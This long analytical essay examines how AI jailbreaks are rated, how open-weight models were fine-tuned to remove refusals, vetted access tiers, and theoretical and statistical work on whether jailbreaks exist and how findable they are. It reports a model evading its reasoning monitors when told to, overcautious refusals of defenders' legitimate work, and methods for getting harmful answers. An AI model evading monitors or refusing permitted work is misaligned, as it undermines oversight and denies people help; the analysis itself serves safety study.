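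A rival with poor safeguards can have the same effect as a rival with a better model. Tom's Hardware illustrates the Forum's baseline with an attack that floods a website with traffic. A jailbreak that helps with such an attack may add nothing, because criminals can already pay for one or use a less protected language model. FAR.AI, by contrast, concluded in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure leading models available.

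Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and each model has a public universal jailbreak. Neither jailbreak gives an attacker anything the other doesn't, so each scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0, even though the public can get expert help with an attack from either model. If one company fixes its model, attackers use the other. If both do, attackers lose that help, but the ratings give neither company a reason to go first.

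The ratings would also depend, oddly, on which company made its repair first. Once the first company has made its repair, the second company's jailbreak is the only remaining source of expert help, so its capability gain could immediately jump from 0 to 4. With Log4Shell, the baseline only rises, because scanners that can detect the flaw keep that ability. With jailbreaks, the baseline can also fall when a rival improves its safeguards, so assessors would have to rate old reports again whenever another company made a major repair.

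One remedy would be to exclude jailbroken rival models from the baseline if their developers could still repair them, and count only tools that will remain available, such as models people have already downloaded. Another would be to have the same assessor rate a technique across every model it affects. An older scale from 0din, described in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, is closer to this second approach because one of its three dimensions is a technique's "blast radius" across models. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is therefore rated as more serious rather than redundant.

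The Forum says developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero through their normal policies and security ratings. In the example of the two companies, this would matter only if those procedures led one of them to make the repair.

### What security teams learned from CVSS

Resilient Cyber supports having a common scale but warns against using it to decide what to repair. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The post cites research finding that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a framework that accounts for more of the circumstances.

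Anthropic and the Forum have avoided part of this mistake by scoring how easily attackers can obtain and use a jailbreak, but these scores are still judgements about what attackers could do. For software flaws, security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which uses observed attacks and other data to estimate how likely criminals are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that using this system can match the risk coverage of a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. Nothing comparable seems to exist for jailbreaks, and developers would have to share far more data about misuse to build it.

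Resilient Cyber's other main objection is that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's computers than in a customer service chatbot. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone.

This objection is stronger for a business that has connected a model to its own systems than for the model's developer. The business needs to know what a hijacked agent could reach. The developer has no single setting to assess, because someone who misuses a public model to attack others can supply their own tools and targets. Still, a developer might reasonably rate a jailbreak as more serious if it works in a product with access to a computer than if it works only in a chat window.

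### Who does the grading

The most important decision in applying Anthropic's scale is whether capability gain is zero or one. A public universal jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0. If it scores one and gets full marks on the other axes, its total is 13 out of 16. A developer that wanted a low rating could stop the scoring by arguing that some existing tool was just as good, without breaking the rule against lowering the provisional level.

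Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They welcome the CJS scale but want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let independent experts hear appeals. Under their proposal, a developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. They would like an independent organisation to eventually grade jailbreaks and coordinate repairs across companies.

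Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* complains that Anthropic is trying to set the rules for the whole industry. Anthropic responds that the scale is an early draft, and that it is working on it with other companies and inviting criticism. The Forum's framework goes further in addressing the complaint, because it belongs to a body with several members and could spare security teams from translating between each company's private ratings. But the Forum's members include the companies whose models need rating, so the framework does not solve the conflict of interest.

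Resilient Cyber prefers an organisation with broader membership and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The post's author is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in the suggestion.

A better scale also does little good if nobody reads the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, SpaceXAI and Google both exclude jailbreaks from their formal programmes for reporting vulnerabilities.

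### What a rating decides

Neither scale binds a developer's decision to release a model. Anthropic's rules assign each jailbreak a level, but they don't require the company to withhold or withdraw a model at CJS-3 or CJS-4. So far, Anthropic has used its scale to rate reports from outsiders. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes the scale as the measure Anthropic uses for submissions to its cyber programme. The Forum presents its ratings as a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

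The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers set their conditions for release in their safety policies, where capability thresholds trigger additional safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule linking its policy to a rating on either scale.

A high rating could still delay a launch. A developer that learned of a CJS-4 jailbreak the week before release would probably want to fix it first, as OpenAI tried to do with the jailbreaks testers reported in GPT-5.6. Governments could also attach consequences to the levels, since Anthropic designed the scale partly for discussions with them. If a government required companies to withdraw any model with an unfixed CJS-4 jailbreak, a one-point difference on one axis could cost a company a lot of money, and it would be hard to justify letting that company do the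 scoring.

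## Releases decided by capability or access instead of jailbreak resistance

A severity score for a jailbreak is useful only while the developer can still act on it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards from their own copy, and the developer can't repair those copies later. OpenAI accepted this when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, so it based its argument for release on what the model could do without safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead gave only vetted users access to the most dangerous functions of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and offered everyone else more heavily guarded versions.

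### Testing gpt-oss after removing its safeguards

Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that a determined attacker will alter the model before using it. Refusals were misleading on one of their tests, a set of long questions about creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the team trained away the refusals and improved its biology skills, the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

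OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without making it worse at general science questions. People had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models, so OpenAI could expect someone to do the same to gpt-oss. The findability of jailbreaks hardly matters in that situation, because in the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, the time an attacker spends evading safeguards falls to roughly zero and the risk depends on what the model can do without them.

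The researchers then tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to browse the web and to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Few attackers could do this, but one skilled group could post the altered model for others to use.

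### How dangerous the altered model became

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both domains. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, as an upper limit on what someone could get by jailbreaking the ordinary version. If gpt-oss did no better, publishing its weights would give attackers about as much as a perfect jailbreak of o3.

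| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead of o3 on one, behind it on the other three |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Slightly better than before the training, within the margin of error, and behind o3 |
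| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

Cyber training achieved little, partly because the original model had never refused the cyber tests. Many of the model's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early, which more hacking practice did not fix. Repeated attempts would help an attacker more than the training did. The team estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would be enough to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

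According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most of the tests another open model already scored about as well.

These results depend on how well OpenAI imitated a capable attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and that their cyber training contained no real, previously unknown flaws. Someone with a better method could get more out of the same weights years later, and OpenAI could not withdraw them. However, OpenAI did not give the other open models in its comparison the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated what attackers already had and overestimated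 what gpt-oss added.

Comparing each release with its predecessors can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If every new open model scores four points higher than the best existing one, and every developer calls this a small increase, attackers will have a model that scores 40 points higher after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended that developers consider absolute risk too.

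The absolute test can quickly become harder to pass, as OpenAI's own models show. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest model yet, which it treats as High in both biology and cyber, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If OpenAI wanted to publish Luna's weights, it could not repeat the argument that the model stays below High without its safeguards. It would have to develop safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which Wallace and colleagues described as a subject for further research, or argue that other open models were already just as dangerous. A developer making only the second argument would be using its competitors' earlier decisions to justify its own.

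### One model under two names

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners. It also limited Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, but this time it sold the public a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

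The arrangement still relied on jailbreak resistance more than one might expect from the restriction on Mythos 5. If only partners can reach a model, an outsider who wants to misuse it has to steal credentials or deceive the developer. Once Fable was on sale, the outsider could instead buy an account and look for a jailbreak. Anthropic had decided by capability who could use the model with few safeguards, but it still needed strong classifiers to stop everyone else from bypassing the safeguards on Fable.

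Even the users whom access rules are meant to favour can lose access. The government's order against Fable 5 in June also left vetted users without Mythos 5. By 30 June, some American organisations had regained access, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group of domestic and international partners.

### What OpenAI required for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached it. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise a Critical model's risks during development too, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

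The evidence of danger included two tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or directions. In one, Astra received a browser's source code and an initial goal, and developed a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Irregular, an outside security lab, was more reserved. In its tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

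In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They must also detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without permission. Jailbreak resistance does little to prevent such actions, because they do not require a malicious user. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, but was also better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

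OpenAI did not claim that Astra was immune to jailbreaks. Its own searches found new techniques for getting help with developing exploits, and it then added defences against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra itself refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed those prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the improvement may be smaller for attacks designed against Astra. The figure excludes the classifiers, which could stop some of the remaining 8.5%.

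These results are better than those OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, in which AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks until launch. OpenAI still withheld Astra's advanced cyber functions from most users. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get them at first. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, the part of its programme for verified defenders that covers common defensive work.

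### How much vetting changes

OpenAI measured how often its models completed security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

For writing exploits, a user's access status matters far more than the choice between these two models. Vetting raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92%, while replacing Sol with Astra for a vetted user raises it by only two percentage points. A criminal might therefore find it easier to pose as a defender, or take over a defender's account, than to find a jailbreak. OpenAI plans for compromised trusted identities and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security. It also keeps many restrictions on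 these users, and Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI has since widened access in stages. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November 2026, lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the organisations with access to its cyber models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes new tools, one of which is still in early access, that look for weaknesses in a company's applications and prepare fixes.

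The same month, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes as a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. OpenAI first released it to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, a perfect jailbreak of the public Astra would still not give an attacker everything these customers have. This makes OpenAI's restriction less dependent on jailbreak resistance than Anthropic's was, because Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model.

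### When one success is enough

Developers had mostly discounted narrow jailbreaks because a serious attack would require many answers. OpenAI still reasons this way about known biological threats. For Astra's cyber safeguards, it prioritized reusable attacks but also tracked "task-specific failures" that enable an important step towards severe harm.

The number of answers an attack requires strongly affects its chance of success. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack and that one blocked request ends an attempt, perhaps because the developer bans the account. A developer that tolerates one successful attack per century can accept a 0.01% chance of success per attempt. If the attack requires n answers, and each request gets through independently with probability s, then sⁿ must stay below 0.01%. If an attack would do ten times as much damage, the developer might tolerate only one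 success in a thousand years.

| Answers needed | Share of requests that may get through, one success in 100 years | Share that may get through, one success in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 32% |

Safeguards that let through four requests in ten would be good enough against the attack that needs ten answers, but far too weak against one that needs a single answer. Greater damage also raises the requirement much more for the single-answer attack, where the safeguards have to become ten times as reliable. A universal jailbreak removes the protection that comes from an attack needing many answers. But where one answer could do severe harm, a narrow jailbreak that gets that answer is as bad as a universal one for that attack.

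Astra brings some cyberattacks closer to the first row of the table. In the browser test, it worked independently for 29 hours from an initial goal, on a task that would once have required a skilled person to guide the model through many exchanges. Unlike with a single answer, though, the monitors can examine this work as it proceeds and stop it at any point, so a jailbreak would have to keep evading them.

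Attackers can also combine a narrow jailbreak with requests that the model permits. OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread individually acceptable steps across several accounts and products. If nine steps of an attack look harmless and the safeguards block only the tenth, the attacker needs only a narrow jailbreak for that step.

A developer that tried to stop every narrow jailbreak would have to refuse much more ordinary work, as Anthropic did with Fable. OpenAI's phrase partly avoids this by including only failures that matter for severe harm. But OpenAI has to predict what an attacker could do with the result to decide which failures matter, and outsiders cannot easily check that prediction.

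### Defenders who are denied access

Restrictions also take useful tools away from people who protect computers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models frequently refused many defenders' requests. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder users more at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could interrupt long tasks that had no obvious connection to security.

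According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that even Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Astra may be far more capable than those models, but that doesn't help defenders when it refuses their requests. Without special access, they get a working proof-of-concept exploit from Astra in only 2.4% of cases, and may do better with a weaker model that answers. This makes OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss look better, since a small company or independent researcher can use an open model without anyone's approval.

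The lost benefit could be large. OpenAI, which sells GPT-6 Cyber, says the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and worked through 948 problems in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Press accounts disagree about whether it developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities or patches for 948 potential ones. ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team reported independently on a review of 27 software projects with several leading models. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. These results come from defenders with access, so they also show what people without it are missing.

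OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that the company should get these capabilities to trusted defenders before attackers use them on a large scale. On this view, a temporary restriction gives defenders time to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find. That works only if the vetted group includes the people responsible for vulnerable systems. Government agencies and large companies are easier to verify than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, though OpenAI does let individuals apply. After attacks on water systems, OpenAI also offered affected American states and water utilities Daybreak access and up to $1 million in free use of its models. It said it planned to extend its support for infrastructure defenders to partner countries.

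Admitting more defenders weakens the restriction. If each trusted account had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being used by an attacker, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be about 5% with 50 accounts and more than 99% with 5,000. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. A developer that relies on vetting must therefore also expect an attacker to gain access, and must limit what one stolen account can do before anyone notices.

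## What a proof that a jailbreak exists would change

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 assuming that some jailbreaks would work on them. This suggests that the existence of a jailbreak does not alone affect a release decision, but not that a developer would be right to ignore a proof of existence. In these cases someone had usually found a working technique, which also provided evidence of how broadly it worked and how hard it was to find. Theorists have since made existence claims without supplying a usable prompt, so existence can be considered on its own.

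### The theorem of 2023

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behaviour that a language model has even a small chance of showing. They score sentences for a given behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

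P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The source P₋ behaves badly and the source P₊ behaves well. Before anyone types a prompt, P₋ has weight α. Safety training makes α small, but α is assumed to stay above zero.

The theorem also assumes that the bad source's average score is no better than a negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before it. Finally, the two sources must remain distinguishable. On average, each sentence from the bad source must be more typical of it than of the good source by at least β on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of e^β.

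The proof relies on the way a prompt changes the weights. If a text looks much more like the work of the bad source, the model continues it mostly as the bad source would. Texts by the bad source favour it by more than β per sentence on average, and at least one text must do as well as the average. Each sentence of that text multiplies the odds by about e^β, so a long enough text outweighs any starting α above zero. Wolf and colleagues showed that the model's average score falls below γ + ε after a prompt of this many sentences:

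(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Experiments with Meta's Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With log 1/α at 18, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3 sentences. Making the starting weight of the bad source a thousand times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences. A defence that generates 100 answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one would add 0.9 sentences.

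A short prompt can still be very hard to find. Five sentences of 15 words each, using a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, allow 10²²⁵ combinations. The proof avoids this search by taking the prompt from P₋, a part of the model that attackers can't reach. Wolf and colleagues made a Llama 2 model misbehave in experiments that used a substitute for P₋. Their results are evidence about findability, which the theorem doesn't provide, but the experiments covered an older open model and traits such as agreeableness, not weapons.

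The theorem also covers only the model, not the classifiers, account bans and anything else a developer puts around it. It does not establish uplift either, because a badly behaved next sentence may contain no accurate instructions.

### Newer theory

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies the filters that the 2023 theorem leaves out. It proves that, for some models, a filter cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles take a fixed amount of computing to solve. The model runs long enough to solve such a puzzle, but the filter does not.

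The result holds for "some models" because Ball and colleagues construct one for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. It doesn't show that the classifiers protecting Claude or GPT-5.6 have this weakness. The researchers also have versions for slower filters, but these assume the model cooperates with the attacker.

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) looked inside the model for the cause of jailbreaks. A language model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers before processing it. Chen and colleagues showed that, unless the model meets some restrictive conditions, small changes to those numbers can push it from refusing towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. Under their assumptions, there is a trade-off between removing every such weakness and keeping the model useful for harmless requests.

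But an attacker types words, and a small change to the numbers may not correspond to any sequence of words. The theory helps explain why jailbreaks persist, but not how long it takes to find one.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Other researchers estimate how often a model misbehaves when the rate is too low to measure directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating the chance that a random input makes a model produce one particular token (a word or part of a word). They used tiny models with at most four layers and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per test to learn the true probabilities, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

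Some of the methods search for inputs that trigger the output, then correct the estimate to account for the search. Others fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate to the rare output, without ever producing an input that triggers it. Even in this simple setting, the methods that searched for actual examples were more accurate. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), studies the same range of probabilities and again works with internal activity instead of text.

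Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. The probability that a random input produces a particular string is easy to estimate at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Since there are 2⁵¹² possible inputs of 512 bits, about 2²⁵⁶ of them should produce that string, but finding even one is computationally infeasible. In principle, a model could likewise have an enormous number of jailbreaks that nobody will ever find.

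A low probability can also be falsely reassuring, because attackers search deliberately and may quickly find a prompt that random sampling would produce once in a billion tries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances in many different wordings, and measured each wording's probability p of getting the harmful answer. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of wordings grows, because −log p for the most dangerous wording roughly follows a power law.

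Suppose the most dangerous of 100 wordings works 0.03% of the time and the most dangerous of 1,000 works 1.8% of the time. Then −log p, where p is the success rate, has fallen from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous of 10,000 wordings will work 14% of the time and the most dangerous of 100,000 will work 37% of the time. A developer that tested only 100 wordings could easily think the model was safe.

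Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. However, they assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers. Red-teamers do adapt, so these forecasts are a poor guide to how long an expert would need to find a jailbreak.

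Even when the wording of a question is fixed, a model can give different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once in its most predictable setting, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over the 10,000 attempts. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

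In a sense, then, an input that defeats a model's training may just be the plain question, asked many times. But a novice would have to recognise the one good answer among thousands of refusals and bad answers, and the provider of a commercial service could easily notice someone sending the same forbidden question 10,000 times.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends rare-event estimation to two frontier models, though the events it studies are excessive use of computing resources, not harmful answers. According to the paper, OpenAI's simulation of how a model will behave after release becomes uninformative for very rare events.

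Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring findability in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. They calculate the chance that a given prompt leads to a harmful answer, then take the highest chance among the prompts an attacker tries within a fixed budget. They tested small open models that refused every direct request when giving their single most likely answer.

| Model | Hidden chance of harm, direct request | Highest chance after trying 18 known templates |
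|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% | 90.7% |

With direct requests, Mistral was about 50 times as likely as Qwen to give a harmful answer, but after 18 attempts with known templates, Qwen was more vulnerable. A developer that knew only the models' failure rates on direct requests could therefore misjudge which one is easier to jailbreak.

### How much is the proof worth?

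Information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it could change what they do. Its value is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 units to its developer, withholding it is worth 0, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak causes 40 units of harm. The developer is 99% sure that a jailbreak exists. If one does, it has a 5% chance of being easy to find and a 95% chance of being hard to find. An attacker finds an easy one 60% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time.

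| Situation | Probability | Expected harm | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak exists | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| An easy one exists | 4.95% | 24 | −14 |
| Only a hard one exists | 94.05% | 0.8 | 9.2 |

If a jailbreak exists, the chance that an attacker finds it is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.9%, and the expected harm is 40 × 0.049, or 1.96. Before seeing a proof, the developer gives a jailbreak a 0.99 probability of existing, so the expected harm is 0.99 × 1.96, or 1.94. Both figures are far below 10, so the developer should release the model with or without the proof, and the proof has no value for this decision.

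A perfect test of findability would be worth much more. The developer would withhold the model if the test showed that a jailbreak was easy to find, and release it otherwise. The test would save 14 with probability 4.95%, so it would be worth about 0.69. A red team that detected 80% of easy jailbreaks and raised no false alarms would be worth about 0.55.

Now suppose the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that a jailbreak exists, but is sure that any jailbreak would be easy to find. Expected harm is 0.1 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.4, so the developer plans to release. A proof that a jailbreak exists would raise expected harm to 24 and reverse the decision. An investigation that is certain to settle the question is therefore worth 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 in advance.

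A proof can matter a great deal when it is surprising and the jailbreak would be easy to find. If the developer is already 99% sure that a jailbreak exists, a proof raises expected harm by only about 1%, so it could change the decision only if the expected harms and benefits of release were almost equal.

These examples treat the proof as independent of how easy the jailbreak is to find. A tester's announcement that she has found one is evidence that it is easy to find, even if she keeps the prompt secret, because she is much more likely to succeed if it is. Suppose the developer who is 99% sure hears this from a tester who searches about as well as an attacker, and whose success is independent of an attacker's given how easy the jailbreak is to find. The probability that it is easy to find rises from 5% to 0.03/0.049, or about 61%, and the expected harm rises to about 15. The developer should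 now withhold the model until it has dealt with the jailbreak.

The proof and the tester's announcement both establish that a jailbreak exists without providing the prompt. But the announcement changes the decision because it is also evidence that an attacker could find one, though this evidence is weaker if the tester had far more skill or access than an attacker. The difference between the proof and the announcement may help explain why US officials suspended Claude Fable 5 only after hearing of a working technique.

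### What a working example adds

A developer that has the prompt can reproduce the jailbreak. It can then check whether the technique works on the public product or only on the model without its outer safeguards, and whether it works on more than one kind of request. A mathematical proof may concern an idealised model, in which case the developer cannot run these checks.

A developer also needs an example of a jailbreak to verify a repair. OpenAI could show that its changes to GPT-5.6 had stopped one particular jailbreak because it had the technique and could try it again. A proof that some jailbreak exists may hold both before and after the repair, so it can't show whether the repair helped.

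Developers usually train classifiers on examples too, as Anthropic did in its 2025 experiment. Wu and Hilton note that ordinary adversarial training likewise requires inputs that cause the unwanted output. They suggest that a developer could instead estimate the probability of that output from the model's internal activity and train the model to lower the estimate. The developer would not need to find a jailbreak first, but this is a proposal based on experiments with tiny models.

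Assessors also need a working technique before they can score a jailbreak on a severity scale. Anthropic could compare Claude Fable 5 with weaker models because Amazon's report described specific tasks. Nobody could make that comparison for a jailbreak known only from a proof that it exists.

Probability estimates are more useful than a proof that a jailbreak exists, even when they come without a working jailbreak. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose which of two AI models should generate attacks for automated red-teaming. Their forecasts were right about which was better 63% of the time, and 79% when the results differed more than a hundredfold. Kapoor and colleagues use their measure to direct red-teamers towards prompts with more hidden risk.

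A bare proof does have one advantage over a working example, which is that researchers can publish it without giving attackers something to copy.

### Should developers' behaviour count as evidence?

Developers earn money by releasing models, so their willingness to ignore existence claims may reflect commercial pressure more than good judgement. A developer gets much of the benefit of a release, while other people bear much of the harm. In the example, the developer might count the harm as 40 when the true harm to society is 400. With the true figure, expected harm would be 19.4 before the proof and 19.6 after it, so releasing the model would be wrong in both cases.

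Commercial pressure could therefore lead developers to release models they should withhold, but it doesn't make the proof more informative. With the example's probabilities and a benefit of 10, the proof would change the right decision only if the harm were between about 204 and 206 on the same scale. Critics of a release would do better to dispute how the developer values the harm or how likely it thinks attackers are to find a jailbreak than to prove again that one exists.

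Existence may look irrelevant only because everyone presumes it, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. A developer that doesn't care whether a jailbreak exists behaves just like one that cares but already assumes it does, so the cases from 2025 and 2026 don't show which kind of developer was involved. The example with a 10% prior shows that a developer that cares should react strongly to a proof if it had good reason to expect that no jailbreak existed.

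If a developer claimed that nobody could bypass its safeguards and made the release depend on that claim, a single valid proof to the contrary would remove the justification for the release. The same would be true if the release depended on the unbreakable guardrails that US officials reportedly demanded of Fable 5. So the practice of major developers supports the principle that a proof that a jailbreak exists should not change a decision that already assumes one does, unless the proof also changes the estimate of how likely someone is to find and use it.

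The 2023 theorem appeared before any of the releases discussed here, so developers have had time to take it into account. They kept releasing models, but this is only weak evidence about how they would treat a proof, because they could reasonably doubt that the theorem's assumptions describe their systems.

A proof might also encourage people to search for jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues warn that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly preceded real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts (programs that control digital money), which exploited a weakness people had considered an unlikely edge case.

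In the example, a proof that encouraged searching would reverse the decision only if it raised the chance of finding a hard jailbreak from 2% to about 23%. Such an increase seems unlikely if the proof only confirms what attackers already believe. It is more plausible if the proof describes a method, as proofs by construction do, and someone makes that method practical. Developers should then respond as they would to any new attack technique, because the method makes jailbreaks easier to find.

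Developers may search harder too, which could make the model safer if they found and repaired the jailbreak first. But the proof gives them little extra reason to search, since it raises the value of a perfect test of findability only from 0.69 to 0.70.

A proof would also barely change the value of monitoring. If monitoring halved the expected harm, it would be worth 0.97 before the proof and 0.98 afterwards, so a developer that already expects jailbreaks should not wait for a proof before paying for monitoring. A proof could matter more for long-term plans. If it covered all future models of a certain kind, a developer could no longer hope to replace monitoring with perfect safeguards.

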